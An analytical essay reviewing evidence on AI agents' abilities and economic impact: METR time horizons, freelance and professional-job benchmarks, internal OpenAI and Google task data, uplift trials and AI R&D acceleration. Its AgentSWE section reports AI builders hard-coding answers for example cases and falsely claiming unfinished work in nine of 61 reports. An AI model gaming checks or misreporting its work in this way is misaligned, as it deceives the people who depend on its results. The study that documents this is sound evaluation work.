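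The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and much worse than the maintainers' times would predict. METR therefore recommends treating a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer, though someone who already knows the project could finish it much faster. The gap between newcomers and insiders should be smaller on METR's main tasks, which it designed to need little background knowledge.

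Automatic scoring also makes agents look better. METR says agents' results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole. For example, maintainers rejected about half of the code changes that had passed the tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data published by OpenAI and Google to argue that agents' horizons on real work inside those companies are much shorter.

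Marcus and Davis also criticised drawing conclusions about AI in general from a set of software tasks. METR agrees that a two-hour horizon in software doesn't apply to other intellectual work. In a follow-up study, it found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

A time horizon may not make sense in some fields, because it depends on tasks getting harder for AI as they get longer for people. METR found only a weak link between the two in tests of understanding video, and Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Where the link is weak, the success rate barely changes as tasks get longer, so a tiny improvement can move the time horizon, the task length at which it crosses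 50%, from minutes to days. The link is strong on METR's software tasks, except among those that take people between 2 and 30 minutes.

### The people behind the times

The accuracy of a horizon depends on the human completion times used to calculate it, and Witkin questions whether METR's testers were numerous and representative enough. The original study used 286 successful attempts at the longer tasks and 236 at the very short ones, and METR's own staff did the very short tasks. In the revised set, 29% of the tasks have no usable human time and rely on an expert's estimate instead.

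The testers weren't typical programmers either. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, which would tend to make their times too short, but they were also new to each task, which would tend to make their times too long. METR thinks its times probably overstate how long an expert would take in a normal job.

Dropping the failed attempts introduces another bias. If most people fail a hard task, the few who finish it may be unusually quick or lucky, which makes the task look shorter than it is. On METR's longer tasks, people often failed more than half the time. METR calculated a time horizon of about an hour and a half for the testers, though it had paid them for up to eight hours per task. METR considers this figure artificially low because its bonuses encouraged people to guess quickly or give up and move on.

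*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from November 2026, tested how much these problems matter by adding the uncertainty in the human times to METR's calculation, which treats each time as exact.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on time horizons |
|---|---|
| Include the uncertainty in the human times | Intervals 14% wider |
| Take failed human attempts into account | Horizons 28% to 47% longer |
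| Assume that all the times are off by as much as people typically differ | Horizons up to 2.3 times longer or shorter |

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. This makes sense, because if every task really takes 2.3 times as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon is 2.3 times longer and the growth rate stays the same. With an error of that size in either direction, a ten-hour horizon could be anywhere from about four to 23 hours. But at one doubling every 3.6 months, that error equals only about four months of progress. Critics can therefore be right that the human times are badly wrong without having shown that progress is slow.

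They would have a stronger case if the error grew or shrank with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler points out that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, though this can't be checked with METR's public data. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than METR reports. If the error ran in the other direction, the true growth would be slower than reported.

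The reanalysis also left METR's tasks unchanged. When METR revised its tasks, the doubling time since 2023 changed by about 20%, so the choice of tasks seems to matter more than the errors in timing them.

### Too few hard tasks

Lee criticizes METR for having too few tasks that the best models can't do. To locate the 50% point, METR needs plenty of tasks on both sides of it. If a model passes nearly everything, METR can tell that its horizon is long but not how long, which is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66.

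METR had already tried to fix this in early 2026 by increasing the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. With the new tasks, the top of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks and estimated the times for the rest. By May, it was warning on its page that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

As models improve, the tasks that can still test them get longer and more expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that adding 50 tasks of 32 hours each, with two people attempting each one, would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work. This could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the cost of designing the tasks.

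METR answered Lee with the harder tasks in the November update. These tasks make a figure like 27 hours possible, but some doubt remains because their lengths are also at least partly estimates. Nguyen and Fithian add that difficulty may not keep rising steadily with length beyond the current range. If it levels off among very long tasks, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, horizons could shoot up without much improvement in the models. Horizons could also stall while the models keep getting better, if difficulty rises steeply.

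## How agents do on real work

METR's tasks are mainly software tasks scored by a program, but much paid work has to satisfy a client or a colleague. Several groups have therefore tested agents on professional jobs, and OpenAI and Google have published figures on the tasks their own staff give to agents. In February 2026, the best scores on three tests of professional work were 4%, 30% and 74%. Much of that spread comes from differences in how the tests choose tasks and define success.

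### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index uses projects that freelancers had completed for clients on Upwork. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, built it with Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, they started with 550 projects and kept 240, leaving out work that involves talking to the client, physical labour or a long wait for results. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very long projects raise the mean to 28.9 hours.

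The agent gets the client's brief and files. Three trained graders compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide, by majority vote, whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good. Scale reports 94.4% agreement between graders, though high agreement is easy to reach when nearly all the agents' work fails.

At the launch in late 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5% of projects, or about six. Nearly half of the failed projects looked amateurish, and more than a third were incomplete. In some, the design of a house changed from one picture to the next.

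By June 2026 the best score on the Remote Labor Index was still only 4.17%. Human Resources Director's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* (2026) presented this as the finding of a new Scale AI benchmark rather than the existing index. Udari Madhushani Sehwag, who worked on the index at Scale, said she didn't expect a rapid jump in scores.

Scores jumped that summer. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports scores of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Sampling error on Fable's score is about five points either way, so the improvement over 4.17% is real. However, better models account for only part of it. Agents now had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised their drafts. The budget had also risen from $30 to $50 per project,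 and to $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more.

Most of the work still falls well short. Fable 5, asked to redesign an engagement ring, produced a much better model than earlier agents had, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a renovated bathroom, made with an image generator, but the accompanying 3D model was a misshapen, untextured block. The published scores don't include GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Opus 5.5.

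### The Berkeley job benchmark

A team led by the University of California, Berkeley, asked more than 250 professionals for projects that had taken them days or weeks. The team turned these and other commissioned tasks into *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a set of 1,490 test cases across 55 fields. The tasks include laying out a circuit board and working out legal fees from a billing register.

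Programs do most of the grading by comparing the agent's files with a reference the agent can't see. Many tasks also have a condition the work must meet to earn any points. For example, instructions for a cutting machine score zero if they would cause a collision, however accurate the finished part would be. The headline pass rate counts only tasks with full marks.

In July, PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) reported that the best system, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, had completed 26.2% of the tasks. Another version of the paper gives 24.0%, with these results by difficulty:

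| Tasks | Full marks | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest group | 38.1% | 64.7 |
| Middle group, covering every field | 22.7% | 36.0 |
| Hardest group | 0.0% | 11.2 |

"Fail" in the headline therefore includes a lot of partly correct work. Whether that work is useful depends on how quickly someone can find and fix the mistakes, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

By November, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* listed Gemini 4 Carbon first with 45.9%. Some of the increase comes from a change in the tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 43.4% on this set of 122 tasks but 38.2% on an earlier set of 147, according to the archived results in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.6% on the new set and 34.2% on the earlier one. On the earlier set, which is closer to the one the Berkeley team used, the best score rose from 24.0% to 38.2% within months.

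Sun and colleagues also found that in about three quarters of Claude Opus 4.7's failures, it had misunderstood the task or chosen the wrong approach, which they attributed to a lack of specialist knowledge. About a third of the public tasks call mainly for graphical software, but agents usually wrote scripts instead of opening it. An agent that starts with the wrong method can carry out every later step correctly and still fail, so fewer errors per step wouldn't fix most of these failures.

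### Why scores range from 4% to 74%

In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) compared the Remote Labor Index with GDPval and *APEX-Agents* (2026). GDPval is OpenAI's set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and APEX-Agents has 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law.

| | Average human time | What counts as success | Best score, February 2026 |
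|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours | Graders find the work at least as good as the freelancer's | 4% |
| APEX-Agents | 2 hours | An AI model checks the answer against a list of required facts | 30% |
| GDPval | 7 hours | Experts prefer the AI's work to a professional's, or call it a tie | 74% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score on the first two tests. Brand and Burnham think it might also have beaten GDPval's official leader, GPT-5.2 Pro, because it did better than a version of GPT-5.2 in another company's run of the test. So a difference between models can't explain the spread.

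Task length can't explain it either, because GDPval's tasks take people longer than those in APEX-Agents. The Center for AI Safety tried to calculate time horizons from the Remote Labor Index and couldn't, because agents did no worse on projects that had taken freelancers longer. Agents need only minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a professional does quickly.

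The type of work matters more. GDPval mostly asks for documents and spreadsheets, which suit language models, while the Remote Labor Index mostly asks for images, video, audio and 3D models. APEX-Agents also revised its tasks to make them harder for models and hid the relevant files among unrelated ones. GDPval gives the agent only what it needs.

A preference also sets a different standard from a pass mark. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its GDPval comparisons, tied 14% and lost 26%. If two equally good professionals competed and tied equally often, each would win or tie

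(1 + 0.14) / 2 = 57%

of the time. A score of 74% therefore means that graders liked the model's work better than the professional's more often than not. It doesn't mean that 74% of the work was ready to send, because a grader can prefer a report that still contains a serious mistake. The Remote Labor Index compares work in a similar way, so a second freelancer probably wouldn't score 100% there. In the Berkeley test, anyone who did everything correctly would.

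The choice of grader can change a score even when the work stays the same. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its overall pass rate for four earlier models matched the human graders' rate of 3.3%. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human graders, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. It ranked the models almost correctly, but its pass rates for these two were more than twice the human graders' rates. To catch the fake bathroom picture, the judge would have had to open the 3D model in the right program, a kind of task that agents do badly.

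All these tests give the agent a complete brief and grade a single submission. A freelancer can ask the client a question or show a draft, and an employee also has to know how the company does things. Brand and Burnham therefore expect high scores to mean that professionals will delegate more and spend more time checking, as programmers already do, rather than that agents can take over whole jobs.

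### Success on the examples and failure on new cases

An agent should do better if it can try out its work before delivering it. Wang, Qian and colleagues tested this in *AgentSWE* (October 2026) by asking coding agents to build or improve other agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. For most tasks, the coding agent received written requirements and two example cases, and could submit drafts and see their scores on the examples. The researchers then froze the finished agent and ran it on six new cases, some of which tested requirements the examples didn't cover.

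Eleven of the 50 agents built from scratch scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples, but those eleven averaged 9.9 on the new cases.

Many of the delivered agents didn't work. In 157 of 270 runs on new cases (58%), the agent failed a basic validity check, nearly always because it stopped with an error or ran out of time, though only 15 runs reached the ten-minute limit. The failures were hard to spot from the code. An AI reviewer rated the code of agents that scored zero almost as highly as the code of the others, except among agents built by the weakest model.

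Crashes explain only part of the low scores. The 50 agents averaged 11.2 on the new cases. If the 270 runs were typical, 58% of all runs scored zero and the other 42% averaged about 27 (11.2/0.42). So even without crashes, the agents would probably have scored far below 90.

Some of those agents had fitted the examples instead of the requirements, and one contained ready-made answers for its two example cases. But a low score on new cases doesn't prove that an agent fitted the examples, since its builder may never have got round to the features the examples left out.

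The five tasks that involved improving an existing agent are a cleaner test because the examples and the new cases came from the same pool. The builders' changes raised scores by 13.1 points on the examples and 1.8 on the new cases. Luck explains some of the difference, since the researchers kept whichever version did best on the examples. But in 14 of the 25 attempts, they found code written specifically for the examples. One builder, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, made its agent look for keywords and follow prepared instructions for the kinds of task it had seen. The agent's score rose by 59.4 points on the examples and fell by 15.1 on the new cases.

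In a small trial with two of the tasks, builders did much better with two examples than with none, but four examples worked no better than two. In another trial, the researchers gave the agents 25 minutes per case and tightened the instructions. The agents averaged 70.3 on the examples and 31.5 on the new cases, and a third of the runs still produced nothing valid.

The final reports could not replace testing. In nine of 61, the builder claimed to have finished something that its own records showed it hadn't. None of these false claims appeared in reports where the builder acknowledged a partial failure, so reports that everything works need the most careful checking.

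The study is weaker as a ranking of models. The main comparison used one build per task, and when GPT-5.6 Sol built the same agent three times, the results scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5. An AI judge graded most of the work. The study also left out GPT-6 and every Anthropic model.

### Tasks inside OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Companies can also count how often agents succeed at the tasks their staff give them. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the share of research tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

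| Kind of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing inference code, which runs finished models | 25% |

The figures for communication, analysis and infrastructure come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and cover broad categories, while the other rows cover specific tasks. The figures for technical questions and training environments come from the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

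Coding is one of the things agents do best, yet inference code ranks last. OpenAI's inference code probably has to fit a large private system and run fast, whereas a benchmark task usually includes everything the agent needs. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that agents also did badly in a small trial of open-ended research. They tried to answer the same questions as two unpublished papers, and the researchers who wrote those papers rejected their attempts.

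Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges the rise since March may partly reflect a change in what researchers delegate. For example, if agents always completed 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of inference-code tasks, their overall rate would be 36% when researchers delegated one monitoring task for every four coding tasks. It would be 52% when they delegated equal numbers, even though the agents had not improved.

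The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) found that between January and August researchers greatly expanded their use of agents for technical help and for monitoring runs, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates. This shift may have raised agents' overall success rate. Comparing tasks of similar length removes some of this effect, but a two-hour monitoring task may still be much easier for an agent than a two-hour coding task.

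The September edition also counted tasks that agents completed with help. Over the previous six months, a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Including those tasks would make the success rate more than twice the rate for unaided work. Both rates are useful. A researcher who saves six hours by giving a five-minute hint gains a lot, but has to follow the work closely enough to notice that the agent needs the hint.

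According to Google DeepMind figures reported in Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Agents handled only about 12% alone. These figures aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's 46%, because a code change can be a two-minute fix or a week's work.

### Naam's 16 minutes

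To compare benchmarks with real work, Ramez Naam estimated in *The Real World vs the Graphs* the task length at which agents inside Google and OpenAI succeed 80% of the time. It was about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for vague or impossible requests and faulty tools.

For comparison, Naam used an index that combines many benchmarks to estimate what METR's method would give for similar models. The estimates were about nine hours, or 33 times OpenAI's figure of 16 minutes, and about six hours, or 41 times Google's figure. METR didn't measure either model. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam reproduces is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's figure.

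OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. The calculation below assigns each group of tasks a single length from the middle of its range (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours) and fits a METR-style curve through the two points.

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Length at 50% success, from the curve | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
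| Length at 80% success, from the curve | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October result at 80% happens to match Naam's, so 16 minutes is believable, but it is only one point on the curve. In the same data, the 50% length is more than two hours, about a twelfth of the 27 hours METR reports for the best public models. That gap is still large, but much smaller than 33-fold.

The choice of success rate matters even more for the trend. Naam argues that OpenAI's 80% length grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmarks would predict. In the table, the 80% length hardly grows, but the 50% length more than doubles, at a rate of about one doubling every five months, compared with every 3.6 months for METR's horizons. Progress on real work does seem slower than on the benchmark here, but the gap is much smaller than the 80% figures suggest. The 80% lengths are also the least certain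 numbers in the table, because they are far shorter than any of the tasks used to calculate them.

Part of the gap may arise because METR's times come mostly from people new to a task. In its small trial on real work, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as insiders, so a task that takes an insider 16 minutes could take a newcomer anywhere from 80 minutes to nearly five hours. Naam accepts that the difference could be as much as tenfold, which would reduce the gaps from 33 and 41 times to about three and four times. But the difference is probably smaller on METR's main tasks, and it's unclear whether the correction applies, since OpenAI describes its task lengths only as the estimated time a human would take.

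Vague requests have a large effect on an 80% figure. If one request in ten is impossible as written, an agent has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. On the October curve, that would shorten the 80% length by about two thirds and the 50% length by less than a third. If one request in five is impossible, the agent has to succeed at all the others to reach 80%, however short the tasks are. Naam's adjustment allows for this at OpenAI, but the result depends heavily on how many requests were impossible. Dealing with vague requests is also part of real work, so a buyer may care more about the unadjusted figure.

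The success rate could also understate improvement if, as researchers come to trust agents, they give them harder problems of the same length. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, so they probably weren't delegating the same work as in March.

OpenAI also used an AI system to decide which tasks had succeeded, and in September it left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If that system is as lenient as the judge in the freelance test, agents are doing worse than OpenAI reports, and Naam's case is stronger. If it counts a researcher's change of mind as a rescue, agents are doing better than OpenAI reports. People could check the system's judgments by timing and grading a random sample of the same tasks by hand, as Scale does with freelance projects.

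## What agents add to output

How much more people get done with an agent depends on more than how often it succeeds. An agent that completes half its tasks can save a researcher most of a day or waste it, depending on how long the researcher spends writing instructions, checking results and repairing failures. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, but an agent can fall well short of that standard and still speed up its user. Researchers use "uplift" to mean the change in what people produce when they use AI, compared with working without it or with an older model.

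### Trials with programmers and lawyers

People's own reports are a poor measure of how much AI helps them, as METR found in 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but their tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer.

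The slowdown was measured among developers who already knew their code very well and were using early-2025 tools, so it is weak evidence about current agents. The error in the developers' own estimates matters more today, because many later claims of large gains also rely on people guessing how long their work would have taken without AI.

METR started a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (between 38% less and 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (between 15% less and 9% more). METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes this as a sign of "material acceleration". Both intervals include the possibility that AI had no effect, so that conclusion depends on what METR thinks the trial missed.

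The trial probably missed the tasks where AI helps most. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. One held back work that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Suppose a developer has ten tasks, one like that and nine that take four hours either way. All ten take 38 hours with AI and 56 without, a saving of 32%. If the developer submits only the other nine, the trial would show no saving.

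Other developers refused to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Some participants ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long any one task had taken. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound. The follow-up makes a speed-up by early 2026 plausible but can't establish its size.

METR's next design avoided the selection problem by giving everyone the same task and access to AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly gave each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

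That is a large gain from one model to another, but the pilot had no group without AI. Compared with working alone, Fable 5 would make people about 1.6 times as fast if Opus 4.6 makes them 10% slower on this task (0.9 × 1.8), and 3.6 times as fast if Opus 4.6 doubles their speed. The comparison also leaves out the hours an agent runs by itself and the cost of its tokens. The task has a single number to improve, which suits agents unusually well.

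Good trials outside software are harder to find. In October, the economist David Autor and six Google researchers reported an experiment with 133 patent lawyers at 11 US firms. According to Market Business News' *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, independent lawyers scored the drafts without knowing who had used an AI drafting assistant. The assistant raised quality by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90. If scores follow a bell curve, the 0.38 gain would lift an average draft above about 65% of drafts written without AI. Only 91 lawyers finished the experiment, and Google paid for it and had patent work with the firms. Because the assistant helped lawyers draft, the result may not apply to an agent that works alone.

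### The budget at which people become cheaper

These trials measure people's time but not the cost of the AI. In July, METR (2026) proposed a measure that puts both in dollars. An agent's "expenditure horizon" on a problem is the budget at which spending on the agent or on a person would buy the same improvement. Below that budget the agent is the better choice, and above it a person is.

A crossing point exists because agents tend to find some improvements quickly and then run out, while people keep finding new ones. According to METR, a company can't double its gain by running a good $1,000 agent twice, because agents can find only certain kinds of improvement and the first run has already found much of what the second could.

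METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible on fixed hardware. Since May 2024, contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR used interviews with two leading contestants and an AI model's estimates to calculate that each further 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours of work. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

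Six models then worked alone on the code, with up to $10,000 each for tokens and computing. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise, so their horizons were zero. The other four had horizons of $600 to $3,300. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster over its whole run. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human work would make training 4% faster.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
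|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The horizon depends heavily on the human cost, which METR knows only roughly and has probably underestimated. METR didn't count the roughly 500 hours one contestant spent over a year thinking and chatting about ideas. A higher human cost would make agents look better. But the contest's maintainer would accept only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He liked a few of the ideas but called most of the changes "mostly fiddling with knobs", and some were brittle tricks for hitting this contest's target.

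METR concluded that agents working alone had contributed very little compared with the roughly $250,000 of human effort in the contest. That conclusion may already be out of date because, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out, METR didn't test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers those models on a related contest about the optimizer, the method that adjusts a model during training. Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap to the human record, compared with 39% for Opus 4.8 and 8% for GPT-5.5.

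Fable 5 had nearly nine days and Opus 4.8 only three, which accounts for part of the difference. But Fable 5 was already ahead after 24 hours, when it had closed about 41% of the gap and Opus 4.8 about 16%, according to Prime Intellect. Prime Intellect doesn't say how much the human record cost, so expenditure horizons can't be calculated from these results, but they suggest that Fable 5's would be well above $3,300.

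### Anthropic's faster progress

Researchers usually work alongside several agents rather than leaving one alone with $10,000, so it is more useful for a laboratory to ask whether its models now improve faster than they used to. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying this and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Its main conclusion, as quoted by thezvi, is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

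The main public evidence is Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that an earlier Anthropic document put the speed-up at 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased models, which outsiders can't test. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. It adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

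METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, again with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff reported far bigger gains. Those using the best internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considers these answers very weak evidence because they came from quick polls on Slack. The 2025 trial is another reason to doubt them.

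"Productive" can refer to speed or to value, and METR (2026) asked about the two separately in a May survey. Speed is how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and value is how much more useful the work is to the person or their team. A researcher who has an agent draw 50 charts in an hour, when three would have been enough, gains a lot of speed and much less value. Counts of code don't separate the two. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

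OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, a question that is harder to answer carelessly. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If six people with agents are worth as much as ten without, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This estimate still relies on a stated preference and assumes that output rises in proportion to headcount, but it is far below 12.

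Even so, a very large gain per researcher could be consistent with models improving only twice as fast, as *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power for training. If each used to contribute one unit of progress per year, the total was two units. Doubling that to four without faster growth in training compute would require three units from algorithms, so algorithmic progress would have to triple.

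Finding better algorithms in turn takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to

√(labour × experiment compute).

With no extra compute, tripling progress then takes nine times as much labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, and raises it to about ten because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. That is close to the 12 times that staff reported, but it doesn't confirm their answers because the calculation assumes that AI caused the acceleration.

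Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes that assumption. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but a laboratory also uses computers to test ideas. If AI lets researchers produce more ideas, Anthropic has a strong incentive to buy more computing power to test them. Tadepalli uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45.

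In this model, tripling progress by adding only labour takes 7.4 times as much labour. If experiment compute also triples, three times as much labour is enough. When Tadepalli accounts for the extra compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls from 80% to less than half.

The two sides could accept the same data and still disagree about the share, since AI may be the reason the extra computers were worth buying. Tadepalli's lower share is the better guide for a company estimating what agents would do for its own work, because the company would also have to pay for the extra computers.

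Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose the removal and which findings it affected. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. That worry is reasonable, but the redactions still leave readers relying on METR's judgment about a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public.

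### Google DeepMind's report and its chief

By contrast, Google DeepMind's October safety report on the Gemini 4 Argon model found no significant overall acceleration of the company's AI research. The Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) reports that the share of code changes staff delegated entirely to agents rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. The safety report also drew on a survey of only 12 senior managers and specialists.

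Google DeepMind's own index, based on 92 tests, had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before. That 30% increase equals the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic, but it was not statistically significant. Half a year of data is too little to distinguish a speed-up of that size from none, so the report doesn't show that Google's pace of progress stayed the same. Argon scored above the trend, which the company credited to more investment and computing power, much as Tadepalli does for part of Anthropic's gains.

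Six weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave AI much more credit. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reports that he attributed the company's faster development to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, describes the same interview, and neither account includes a measurement. Things may have changed since the October report, as Google released another model, Neon, in November. The emphasis may also differ because one source is a safety report and the other is an interview about catching up with rivals. Until Google publishes newer figures, the October report is the better evidence.

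### Companies, customers and the US economy

Agents should help most at AI laboratories, because the staff write code and know the tools. Outside the laboratories, the most quoted figures are about failure, and they are weaker evidence than they seem.

In June 2025, the research firm Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027. This is a forecast, though people often cite it as a count of actual cancellations. Gartner published it with a poll that asked 3,412 webinar attendees how much their organisations were investing in agents.

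The claim that 95% of organisations get no return from generative AI comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from MIT's NANDA project. The report draws on interviews with 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders and a review of about 300 public projects. It found that 60% of organisations had looked into specialised tools, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into use with a measurable effect. The 95% therefore includes organisations that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, about one in four succeeded. Most of these tools weren't agents, and all predate the coding agents of 2026.

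Better agents may not change this quickly. In May, Faster, Please! argued that a new record on METR's chart would not by itself persuade American companies to hand control to agents.

Revenue growth is evidence for the opposite conclusion. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at a rate of 8 times a year in early 2026. Todd later put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion a year by July.

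The growth rate is rising partly because Anthropic is becoming a larger part of the total. Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so total growth speeds up even if neither company's does. Todd argues that customers probably get more value than they pay for, because competition from free models keeps prices down. That seems right for customers who renew a tool after using it for a year, but it is less clear for companies still running trials or start-ups spending their investors' money.

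Consumer agents have many users but have yet to change much of what people buy. Agents placed only about one in every 635,000 Uber orders in the week of Halloween.

Any effect of agents on the US economy as a whole is still hard to see. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had grown 2.1% in a year, a rate at the low end of its range over the past two years. The economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% if the accompanying stock market boom is included. The effect is small for such a large boom because most of the money is spent on imports. It also doesn't show that agents work, since building a data centre adds to GDP whatever its computers later do. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

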